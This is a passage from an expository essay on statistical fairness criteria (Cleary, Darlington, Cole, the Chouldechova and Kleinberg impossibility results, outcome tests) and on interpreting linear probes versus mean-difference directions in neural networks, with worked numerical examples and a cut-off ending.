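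In the worked cases with a correlation of 0.6, that gap was 0.53 standard deviations. A direct regression would flag such a network even if its labels were accurate and it predicted them as well as possible.

### The same split in educational testing

American psychologists debated much of this in the 1960s and 1970s. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the debate to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to question whether tests for jobs and college places were discriminatory. T. Anne Cleary gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. She called a test biased for members of a group if a common regression line consistently overpredicts or underpredicts their later results.

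Cleary's regression predicted college grades from test scores. If grades measure merit, this is reverse regression, because it compares the merit of people with equal scores. Labour economists considered this direction unusual, but it was standard in testing, probably because an admissions officer sees the test score first and wants to know how the student will do. Hutchinson and Mitchell call the other direction the "converse Cleary" criterion.

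Cleary found little evidence of bias in the SAT, a college admissions test, at three colleges. Larger studies later found that it overpredicted black students' grades, which by this definition means it favoured them. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, warn that the opposite regression, which predicts test scores from grades, can reverse such a conclusion. Minority students might also have lower test scores than majority students with the same grades, which would suggest bias against them.

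In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed several definitions of a fair test as conditions on correlations. In the notation used for the pay dispute, each one fixes how far the better-qualified group may lead on the score, given its lead on merit (m_x) and the correlation r within each group:

| Darlington's definition | Permitted lead on the score | If m_x = 0.5 and r = 0.6 | Modern counterpart, in averages |
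| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Cleary's) | m_x/r | 0.83 | Sufficiency |
| 2 (Thorndike's) | m_x | 0.5 | None |
| 3 | r m_x | 0.3 | Separation |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Equal average scores |

Direct and reverse regression conflict in the range between Definitions 1 and 3. Definition 2, which Darlington derived from a proposal by Robert Thorndike, falls within that range, and scores that satisfy it normally satisfy neither of the other two. Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

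As the test gets worse at measuring merit, Cleary's definition requires a wider score gap between the groups, while definition 3 allows only a narrower one. If r falls to 0.3, Cleary's definition requires a lead of 1.67 on the score, and definition 3 allows 0.15.

In *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, Nancy Cole proposed that people who could succeed should have the same chance of selection regardless of group. Like separation, this criterion conditions on the outcome, but only for people who would succeed. Cole noted that it satisfies Darlington's definition 3.

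In one of Cole's examples, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The test predicts performance equally well in both groups, but the minority average is one standard deviation lower. Half of the majority applicants and 31% of the minority applicants could succeed. Cole gives the shares selected and the equal chances of 32%, and the other figures follow from the example's distributions.

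| | Same cutoff for both groups | Cole's equal opportunity cutoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority applicants selected | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Majority applicants selected | 23.9% | 20.9% |
| Chance of selection for minority applicants who could succeed | 10% | 32% |
| Chance of selection for majority applicants who could succeed | 37% | 32% |
| Success rate of selected minority applicants | 74% | 61% |
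| Success rate of selected majority applicants | 76% | 78% |

With a single cutoff, selected applicants from the minority and majority groups succeed at similar rates, but a capable minority applicant has less than a third of a capable majority applicant's chance of being selected. Cole's cutoffs equalize those chances but create a gap of 17 percentage points between the two groups' success rates. The institution's overall success rate falls by only about one percentage point.

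Borsboom and colleagues also prefer to condition on merit, but they mean true ability rather than later grades. Their standard, measurement invariance, requires people of equal ability to have the same distribution of test scores in every group. They object, among other things, that if the groups differ in average ability, a test designer could satisfy Cleary's definition by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group.

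Test designers still apply the same idea to individual questions. They look for questions that equally able people from different groups answer correctly at different rates, usually using the total test score as a proxy for ability. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that a similar method for models might compare the inputs of people with the same output. For example, an auditor could compare the incomes of loan applicants with the same predicted chance of repaying.

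Running a separate reverse regression for each input would resemble Kamalich and Polachek's approach to education, tenure and experience, and Cain's objection to that approach applies here too. If the groups are strong on different inputs, people from different groups with equal scores will differ on individual inputs, even when the model does not use group membership.

Research on definitions of test fairness largely stopped after 1976. Cole wrote in 2001 that this research had produced no generally agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

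### The impossibility theorems

The conflict came up again in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with a high-risk rating reoffended at similar rates in both groups. ProPublica had found that COMPAS violated separation, and Northpointe defended the tool by arguing that it satisfied a form of sufficiency.

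A hypothetical example shows why both findings can be true. An employer considers 100 men, 50 of whom are qualified, and 100 women, 35 of whom are qualified. The table gives the employer's decisions about the men and two possible sets of decisions about the women.

| | Qualified, hired | Unqualified, hired | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
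| Women, version A | 20 | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Women, version B | 28 | 13 | 7 | 52 |

Version A satisfies sufficiency. In both sexes, 80% of the people hired and 20% of the people rejected are qualified. But the employer hires 80% of qualified men and only 57% of qualified women, so separation fails.

Version B satisfies separation, because the employer hires 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people of either sex. Sufficiency now fails, since only 68% of the women hired are qualified.

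Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict follows from an identity. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of its hires who are qualified. Then

share of unqualified people hired = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × share of qualified people hired

The identity holds because the number of unqualified hires equals the number of qualified hires times the ratio of unqualified to qualified hires. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, the employer can't hire the same share of qualified people from each group and also the same share of unqualified people, unless it hires no unqualified people or no qualified people. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the tool could not have equal error rates for both groups at any cutoff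 where its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate the probability that a person has some property. They require calibration, which means that in each group, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the property. They also require people who have the property to get the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who lack it.

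A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Let s₁ be the average score of people with the property and s₀ the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to p, the share of its members with the property, so

p = p s₁ + (1 − p) s₀

which rearranges to p(1 − s₁) = (1 − p)s₀. If s₁ and s₀ are the same for both groups but p isn't, this can hold only if s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0, which means perfect prediction.

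The exceptions are groups with the same average merit and perfect prediction, which are essentially the exceptions in the linear proof for direct and reverse regression. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data come close to one of these exceptions.

Weaker versions of the criteria are easier to combine. *Fairness Metrics* (2020), a comparative analysis, notes that equal opportunity and equal PPV can hold together even if the groups differ in p, as long as the share of unqualified people hired also differs. For example, the invented employer could hire 28 qualified and 7 unqualified women. For each sex, it would then hire 80% of qualified people, and 80% of its hires would be qualified. But it would hire only 11% of unqualified women, compared with 20% of unqualified men, so it would have to judge women more accurately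 than men.

Whether a test satisfies separation can also depend on how finely an auditor measures merit. In an example from Borsboom and colleagues, every applicant is suitable, but the test wrongly rejects 16% of people at the lower of two ability levels and 2% at the higher, whatever their group. One group has 80% of its members at the lower level and the other has 20%, so the test rejects 13% of the first group and 5% of the second. The test satisfies separation if merit means ability, but not if merit means only being suitable or unsuitable.

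### Comparing decisions and comparing their results

Someone auditing a bank or a police force usually can't see the estimate behind each decision. Benchmark tests, which compare decision rates, and outcome tests, which compare success rates, can be run without it. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains that equal outcomes in hiring would mean that the men an employer hires are as likely to be skilled as the women it hires.

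The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test for cases where data on applicants' qualifications are missing. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally creditworthy minority applicants. But the test compares average repayment across all borrowers, whereas a double standard concerns the applicants who only just qualify.

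Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how outcome tests can mislead. Suppose police officers search any driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying it, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%. The outcome test suggests that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence, although they use the same threshold for everyone.

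The officers' estimates in this example satisfy sufficiency, because a 50% estimate means a 50% chance for any driver. Sufficiency fails only when the auditor replaces the estimates with a record of who was above the threshold. An auditor who can see a model's scores can avoid the problem by comparing people with the same score, particularly near the threshold.

Adding a benchmark test can help, but not always. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations with the same observed rates. Officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both tests suggest discrimination against the first group. That conclusion is correct if the search thresholds are 30% for the first group and 35% for the second. But thresholds of 30% and 25% can produce the same rates if the second group's risks are more spread out, in which case officers are discriminating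 against the second group.

### When both tests agree

Gaebler and Goel's condition for trusting two tests that agree is that the share of people who belong to a given group must either only rise or only fall as estimated risk rises. The case with thresholds of 30% and 25% violates this condition. Their theorem also assumes a threshold within each group, although a more general version allows some inconsistency.

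Their proof starts from a lender whose threshold for women is no higher than its threshold for men. Under the assumption about risk, one sex is the better risk in two respects: at any common threshold, more of its applicants qualify, and those who qualify repay more often. (Ties are possible.)

If a lender's threshold for women is no higher than its threshold for men, the benchmark test and the outcome test can't both indicate discrimination against women. When women are the better risk, they get loans at least as often as men, so the benchmark test can't indicate it. When men are the better risk, female borrowers repay no more often than male borrowers, so the outcome test can't indicate it.

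The benchmark test in this theorem compares overall approval rates without controls, whereas a direct regression compares people with the same measured qualifications. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when a direct regression with controls agrees with a reverse regression. In Goldberger's example with errors in each qualification, the two regressions could agree and both be wrong.

Leaving out controls has an advantage, because a control can hide discrimination. Gaebler and Goel give the example of officers who search people on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An analysis that controls for neighbourhood would miss this discrimination.

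They ran simulations to see how the combined test performs when the assumption holds only approximately. The simulations used risk estimates from lending, bail decisions, police searches and law school admissions, with many combinations of thresholds for the two groups. When the combined test indicated discrimination, it almost always identified the right group. The outcome test alone often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against the group that the decision maker favoured.

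However, the combined test is often inconclusive. If one group is a much better risk, it tends to have both more approvals and better outcomes even when the decision maker moderately favours it. This happened often in the law school simulations, where the groups' chances of passing the bar exam differed widely. Birnbaum's rule for salaries has a similar weakness, so an inconclusive result from either test should not be taken to show that there was no bias.

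Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people and 32 against Hispanic people, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people. The data were too incomplete to check the assumption about risk directly, so support for it comes mainly from the other police data set.

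### The moral case for each criterion

The argument for separation is that people who could do a job, or who won't commit another crime, have a complaint if their chance of a good decision depends on their group. Cole thought this complaint especially strong when an institution's test works poorly for one group. In one of Cole's examples, an institution that chooses the applicants with the best predicted results admits no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could succeed. Cole argued that the institution should bear the consequences of its failure to find a better predictor.

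The best reply is that an institution doesn't know who will succeed when it selects applicants. To give those who would succeed the same chance of acceptance in every group, it may have to set different cutoffs for different groups. In Cole's example with 100 places, it would accept some minority applicants with about a 50% chance of success and reject majority applicants with chances as high as 68%. Many people consider that unfair, and it can be illegal. The US Employment Service began ranking applicants within their own ethnic groups in 1981, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice.

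Sufficiency matters most to someone who has to act on the score, because it removes an incentive to treat men and women with the same score differently. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a decision maker has this incentive if a score of 70, for example, means different things for men and women.

But a score can satisfy sufficiency while ignoring everything about a person except their group. Suppose the invented employer scored every man 50% and every woman 35%, because those are the shares of men and women who are qualified. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but no woman could improve hers by being better qualified. This is an extreme form of what economists call statistical discrimination. Chicago Booth gives the example of an employer who won't hire a young woman because women have more often left work to start a family.

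I think this makes sufficiency alone weak evidence of fair treatment, though a score that lacks it is hard to use responsibly. A violation of separation is closer to what a rejected applicant would complain about, but checking for one requires a trustworthy measure of merit, and past discrimination can distort that measure in two ways.

The record of merit may be wrong. Suppose supervisors rate women one point below men of the same ability, and a model's scores reproduce those ratings exactly. If the ratings count as merit, the model satisfies both criteria, yet it gives women lower scores than equally able men. The same concern applies to COMPAS, because the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. A better measure of merit would help whichever way the auditor runs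 the regression.

The other possibility is that the record is accurate but reflects unequal opportunities, such as worse schools. A more precise measure would still show the gap. Darlington suggested that institutions should then decide openly how much predicted performance they would give up to select someone from a disadvantaged group, and add that amount to the person's predicted result. Cole worried that this could lead institutions to overlook whether the people they selected would succeed, and wanted institutions to weigh the social good of selecting them against the harm done if many of them failed.

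## Predicting the representation from the group, or the group from the representation

An auditor who wants to know where in a network a score gap between groups comes from has to relate group to the activations. An encoding regression predicts the activations (h) from group (z), and a decoding regression predicts z from h. Each gives one coefficient per activation, and researchers have used both sets of coefficients as a network's "direction" for a concept. The two directions can differ so much that the same model looks biased towards men with one and against them with the other.

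### The pattern and the filter

With only two groups, the encoding regression amounts to a subtraction:

m_h = E(h | z = 1) − E(h | z = 0)

If z = 1 for men, each entry of m_h is the men's average on one activation minus the women's. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls such a vector a pattern. In brain recordings, a pattern shows how strongly and with which sign a signal appears in each channel.

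The decoding regression looks for weights f that make the weighted sum f·h a good guide to group. A good guide has a large gap between the groups' averages and little variation within each group. Let S be the within-group covariance matrix, a table of how each activation varies with every other among people of the same group. The gap is f·m_h and the variance within groups is fᵀSf. The squared gap is largest relative to the variance when

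f = S⁻¹ m_h

or any multiple of it. This is the filter. A least-squares probe has exactly this direction, while logistic regression and other linear classifiers use different criteria but also choose weights that cancel noise.

If the activations were uncorrelated within groups and equally variable, the pattern and the filter would point in the same direction. Otherwise, the filter depends on the noise as well as the group difference. Both also depend on the units: multiplying one activation by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the pattern by 1,000 and divides its entry in the filter by 1,000.

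Multiplying the filter by S recovers the pattern, since S S⁻¹ m_h = m_h. Haufe and colleagues prove more generally that, for any linear probe, multiplying the weights by the overall covariance matrix of h and dividing by the variance of the probe's output gives how each activation varies with that output. The result therefore describes the group difference only as well as the probe tracks group. For a least-squares probe, this calculation is unnecessary because the result is proportional to m_h, which an auditor can compute one activation at a time.

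### A two-neuron example

The simplest example from Haufe and colleagues has one channel that records a signal plus a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and another that records only the disturbance. A network with two neurons can have the same structure:

h₁ = z + n

h₂ = n

Here n is noise unrelated to group, perhaps the length of the text, with an average of zero. Neuron 1 is 1 higher for men on average and neuron 2 has the same average for both groups, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter is (1, −1), because subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 cancels the noise and recovers group perfectly (h₁ − h₂ = z).

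(Strictly, S has no inverse here, because both neurons contain exactly the same noise. If each neuron also has a little noise of its own, with a hundredth of the variance of n, the formula gives a filter of (1, −0.99).)

The probe's weights are equally large on both neurons, although neuron 2 by itself carries no information about group. Someone looking for "gender neurons" among the large weights would select neuron 2. Deleting it would make group harder to read from the network but would not change the difference between men's and women's averages.

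The sign can also mislead. Suppose the model's score is h₁ + 2h₂:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step along the pattern | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| One step along the filter | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average man minus average woman | +1 | 0 | +1 |

An auditor who took the filter as the "male direction" would conclude that the model scores men lower, when it scores them one point higher on average. The −1 correctly describes how the score changes when neuron 1 rises while neuron 2 falls, but men and women don't differ in that way.

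When the score is a weighted sum, the pattern always gives this sign correctly, because the dot product of the score's weights and m_h is the average score gap.

### What the two regressions share

Since f = S⁻¹ m_h, the filter is zero exactly when the pattern is. The proof in *LEACE* extends this beyond least squares to every linear probe trained with a convex loss (a measure of error for which averaging predictions never increases the average error). With such a loss, replacing each person's activations with their group's average can't increase a linear probe's expected loss. If the two averages are equal, everyone then gets the same prediction, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

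Both regressions also miss the same differences between groups. For example, if men's activations are more spread out than women's but have the same averages, neither a difference of means nor a linear probe will detect the group.

The equivalence assumes unlimited data. In a small sample, a probe may find a group difference that a neuron-by-neuron comparison misses. Suppose the noise n in the two-neuron example has a standard deviation of 10. A probe can still read everyone's group from h₁ − h₂. But neuron 1 differs between the groups by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so an auditor testing it alone would need nearly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

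Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that this advantage of decoding comes from how it handles correlated noise and from the practice of testing decoders on fresh data, not from its direction. They consider the direction a technical matter when the goal is only to establish that information is present.

### Evidence from simulated brain recordings

Whether the pattern or the filter is useful depends on the purpose of the analysis. Haufe and colleagues give the examples of a surgeon, who needs the pattern to know where a brain function is located before cutting, and a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, which requires the filter.

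In another of their examples, the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. The two conditions differ by 3 units on channel 1 and not at all on channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has a filter of (1, 2). Its output correlates 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone, so the large weight on channel 2 improves the prediction even though that channel contains no signal.

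They also simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels and a known true pattern. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. Patterns computed from the classifiers' weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The weights themselves correlated with it at 0.44 without regularization (a penalty on large weights), and at 0.65 or 0.76 with regularization, depending on the penalty.

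Regularization helped, but not enough to make the weights safe to interpret. A penalty that sets most weights to zero can give an especially misleading impression of precision, because a filter that uses few channels may still extract a signal present in many.

### Concept activation vectors

Image researchers often summarize a concept by a concept activation vector, a direction in a network's activations that is meant to stand for something a person would recognize, such as a plaster on a photograph of skin. They usually take the weights of a linear classifier, which makes the vector a filter. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared these vectors with patterns in three image networks, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. They controlled the concepts themselves:

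- In ISIC2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- In a set of X-rays of children's hands, used to estimate bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one age class.
- With FunnyBirds, which generates artificial birds, they made ten classes, each defined by one body part, and chose the other parts at random.

Running the same image with and without the concept and subtracting the activations gave the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three data sets, the pattern was closer to this direction than the filter was. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

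The alignment test suits the pattern because both the pattern and the true direction are differences in activations. It is the right test for learning how a concept changes the representation. Separation matters more to someone who only wants to detect the concept, and Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for that.

The choice also affects estimates of how much a model relies on a concept. A common method takes a small step along the concept's direction and checks whether the model's output rises or falls. Pahde and colleagues tried it on a two-dimensional classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves the activations along (1, 1). The contributions of the two coordinates to the output cancel, so the classifier's true sensitivity to the concept is zero.

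They then added distractor noise along a single line and rotated that line. The pattern gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle. The filter gave a sensitivity that changed with the angle, even though the classifier and the concept stayed the same.

Their derivation for a similar simulation shows how large the error can be. If the concept lies along the horizontal axis and the distractor has a variance of 1, the slope of the filter has the size

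sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

where τ is the distractor's rotation from the vertical and σ² is the variance of the background noise. With τ at 45 degrees and σ² at 0.1, the slope is 0.83, and the filter points about 40 degrees away from the concept. Once τ passes 90 degrees the filter tilts to the other side, which can turn an apparent positive influence into a negative one.

FunnyBirds provides a check on real networks, because a network has to use the defining part to classify these birds correctly. The pattern gave the maximum possible sensitivity in all three networks. The filters gave the maximum in ResNet18 but understated how much VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 rely on that part.

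Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to stop relying on an unwanted concept, penalizing sensitivity along either the filter or the pattern direction. When they brightened every X-ray in the test set, EfficientNet-B0 was 46% accurate before retraining, 47% to 50% after retraining with filters and 61% after retraining with the pattern. However, retraining with the pattern lowered accuracy on unaltered X-rays from 79% to 74%. In the skin photographs, where the plasters were real, retraining with the pattern made the same network somewhat less sensitive to plasters but lowered its accuracy on images with them from 82% to 79%.

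### The same gap in language models

Pattern and filter also differ in language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied representations that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B computed while reasoning step by step. They copied each representation separately into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict whether the model would then answer correctly.

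The probes distinguished successful copies from the rest fairly well, with an average AUC of 84% in LLaMA and 80% in Qwen (chance is 50%). But their weights did not point along the difference between the two averages, so Mehrafarin and Konstas instead used averages to build directions for changing the models' answers. The probes predicted success on a task rather than a social group, but the formulas are the same for both.

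The filter is also less stable because it depends on an estimate of the noise. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measured stability by splitting the data into halves and comparing the directions fitted to each. For English text in one model, the agreement was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. For Yoruba, it was 0.11 and −0.02, so a difference of means can be unreliable too.

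An auditor can also choose a direction between the filter and the pattern. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a family of directions that runs gradually from the filter to the pattern. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the species, results improved steadily as the direction got closer to the pattern.

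### When the pattern misleads

A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of inputs, including differences the researcher wasn't interested in. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) sought separate directions for six traits by modifying prompts and subtracting average activations. The resulting directions (the patterns) were nearly the same for every trait, because they mostly reflected whether the prompt had been modified. The weights of trained probes (the filters) did separate the traits. They were almost perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 in the model Qwen3-235B (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction).

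Bias audits that use data from real applicants have this problem whenever men and women differ in anything besides gender. If the men in the data have more experience than the women, the pattern for gender includes the network's representation of experience. A probe doesn't solve this, because it can use experience to predict gender. Haufe and colleagues point out that neither approach can separate signals that are correlated in the data.

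Adding experience to the encoding regression makes the group coefficient compare men and women with equal experience. However, Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that encoding weights become hard to interpret when there are several predictors, because each weight reflects what a predictor adds to the others, not how informative it is alone. In their example, a brain region responds only to faces, but a model with no face predictor might still explain its activity by giving large weights to descriptions of other things that tend to appear alongside faces.

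Errors in the measure of experience also bias the group coefficient here, as they do in direct regression, because the coefficient still includes part of the difference due to experience.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest interpreting only how accurately a model predicts, and ignoring its weights. That is sound advice for testing whether a representation contains information about group, but it is of limited use in a bias audit because accuracy doesn't show which group the model favours.

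### What each regression says about causes

An activation can differ between groups without group membership causing the difference. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions each kind of model supports. It distinguishes experiments in which the researcher randomizes a stimulus and then records brain activity from experiments in which the activity comes before a response, such as a movement.

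A feature is relevant in encoding if it is related to the stimulus or response on its own. It is relevant in decoding if removing it from the full set of features would make the best possible prediction worse. The rules assume that there is enough data to detect every such relationship and that separate causal effects never cancel exactly.

| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Randomized stimulus | Later response |
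| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Not tested | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Yes or no | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Only an indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Provides context | Provides context |

Decoding alone is inconclusive for two reasons. It can include a feature that the stimulus doesn't affect, such as neuron 2, which only helps remove noise from neuron 1. It can also miss a real effect. If a stimulus changes one region and that region changes another, the second region adds no information about the stimulus once the first is in the model.

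Weichwald and colleagues argue that decoding weights on uninformative channels can be more than a nuisance. Combined with an encoding model, these weights show that a feature "provides brain state context", and decoding can also help to distinguish direct from indirect effects. In recordings from 18 men who saw on-screen instructions to rest or to plan a reaching movement, combining encoding and decoding suggested that the instruction affected some higher brain areas only through other areas.

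Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, show how badly decoding weights can go wrong even with unlimited data and a correct linear model. In their first example, a stimulus affects four brain regions:

| | V | D | C | T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True effect of the stimulus | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Encoding coefficient | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Decoding weight, all regions included | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
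| Decoding weight, V left out | – | −1/7 | −1/7 | 1/7 |

With all four regions in the decoder, the stimulus seems to affect only V. If V is left out of the decoder, the stimulus seems to suppress C, even though it actually excites C.

In their second example, activity in several regions affects how well a person performs a task, and neither the encoding model nor the decoding model recovers the true effects. One region improves performance by 1 for each unit of activity, but its encoding coefficient is −1/5 and its decoding weight is 0. Another region has no effect on performance, but its encoding coefficient is −12/5.

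These rules also apply to audits of networks. When an auditor randomly assigns male and female names to otherwise identical résumés, the name is a randomized stimulus, so the average difference in each activation is an effect of the name. A probe's weights don't measure that effect. With real applicants, group is not randomized, so even the encoding regression may reflect differences in experience or occupation.

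The model's score, on the other hand, is a response. An activation that differs between men and women might not influence the score, and a probe can't show whether it does. Neuroscientists often can't go further than a probe, but an auditor with access to the network can read the weights that turn the final layer into a score, or change the activations in an earlier layer and see whether the score changes.

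## Which direction changes what the model does

A probe can show that a network contains information about a property, but not that the network uses it. To find out whether a network uses a direction, an auditor has to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

Researchers usually test whether a direction changes what the model does by steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the network runs, or by ablation, which removes the part of the activations along the direction.

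### Better outputs, more readable bias

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) gave an early sign that how easily a bias can be read from a model's representations and how much the model uses it can diverge. The bias studied was a shortcut in the training data, not a social prejudice. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, when the second sentence used only words from the first, it tended to follow from it, so a model could do well by checking for shared words.

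On sentences designed to defeat this shortcut, an ordinary version of the language model BERT scored 38.9%. Eight debiased versions, trained to focus on examples the shortcut gets wrong, scored between 53% and 75%. Yet a linear probe could detect shared words more easily in all eight than in the ordinary model. The probe compressed the labels for shared words by a factor of 3.2 using the ordinary model's activations, and by factors of 3.6 to 4.9 using the debiased models' activations. One plausible reason is that a model has to detect the shortcut to discount it.

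*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) applied the same kind of probe to gender bias. It found that the probe could expose superficial debiasing, in which a model's outputs become fairer while the bias remains easy to extract from its representations.

### Accurate probes that change nothing

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for the direction that Llama-2-7B uses for a person's year of birth. They gave the model 8,000 prompts saying that a named person "was born in 19", so that the next digit would be the decade. They recorded the activations at the last token of the name.

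To test a direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's value along that direction with the second's. If the model uses the direction for birth year, its prediction for the first person should move towards the 1980s. The error after a swap is the squared distance, in decades, between the new prediction and the second person's decade.

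They compared three ways of finding a direction. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that predict birth year with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. The third method searches for the direction along which swaps work best, regardless of how well it predicts birth year.

| Direction | Prediction error on the fitted data | Error after a swap | Variance of activations along it |
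| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The least-squares probe predicted birth year best, but swapping values along its direction did not reduce the error, which was 13.7 with or without the swap. Ridge regression roughly halved the error, but the comparison favored it somewhat because Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties and kept the one that worked best in swaps. The best direction still gave only partial control, typically missing by about 25 years.

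Part of the least-squares probe's advantage in prediction came from overfitting. On fresh data its error rose to 0.38, against 0.28 for ridge regression, so a check on new prompts would have raised suspicion. That check doesn't always work. In a small network trained on sequences from a simple random process, the least-squares probe predicted about ten times better than ridge regression even on fresh data, but steering along its direction still had almost no effect.

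The least-squares probe fails because it puts too much weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another, the weight on each component is

weight = covariance with birth year / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of prompts and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. In any sample, even an irrelevant component has some covariance with birth year by chance. The typical size of that covariance is proportional to the component's standard deviation, but the formula divides it by the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. The less a component varies, the larger the weight it gets from chance alone.

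Birth year had a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling. With 8,000 prompts, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a least-squares weight with a magnitude of about 1.1. A relevant component with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with birth year gets a weight of only 0.5. With the penalty that Emneby and colleagues selected (λ = 10,000), the irrelevant component's weight falls below 0.0001, while the relevant component's weight falls only to 0.22.

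Swaps along the least-squares direction then have little effect for two reasons. People differ so little along it that a swap barely changes the activations, and the components that dominate it seem to play no part in the prediction. Emneby and colleagues searched all combinations of the 100 most heavily weighted components for a direction that would change the predicted decade, and found none. (Those 100 held about a third of the probe's squared weight, so the search was not exhaustive.)

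This differs from the noise cancelling that gave neuron 2 a large weight in the two-neuron example. A probe has to cancel noise even with unlimited data, whereas chance covariance shrinks as the sample grows. But sampling can't be the whole explanation. For the small network, Emneby and colleagues fitted their main probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, and small covariances still remained, which least squares also magnified. They don't establish where these covariances come from.

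### From the probe to the mean difference

When the target is membership of one of two groups, a ridge penalty turns the probe's direction towards the difference between the groups' averages. With no penalty the direction is the filter, and as the penalty grows without limit it becomes the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested which directions along this path are best for detecting a concept and which are best for changing it. In the notation used for patterns and filters, each direction is proportional to

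(S + λI)⁻¹ m_h

where I is the identity matrix. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with two main concepts: whether an answer to a question is true, and whether a review is positive.

A stronger push usually changes the concept more, but it also disturbs everything else the model does. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions at strengths that equally changed the model's next-word predictions after 200 unrelated sentences. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to the best false one, and for sentiment as the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones.

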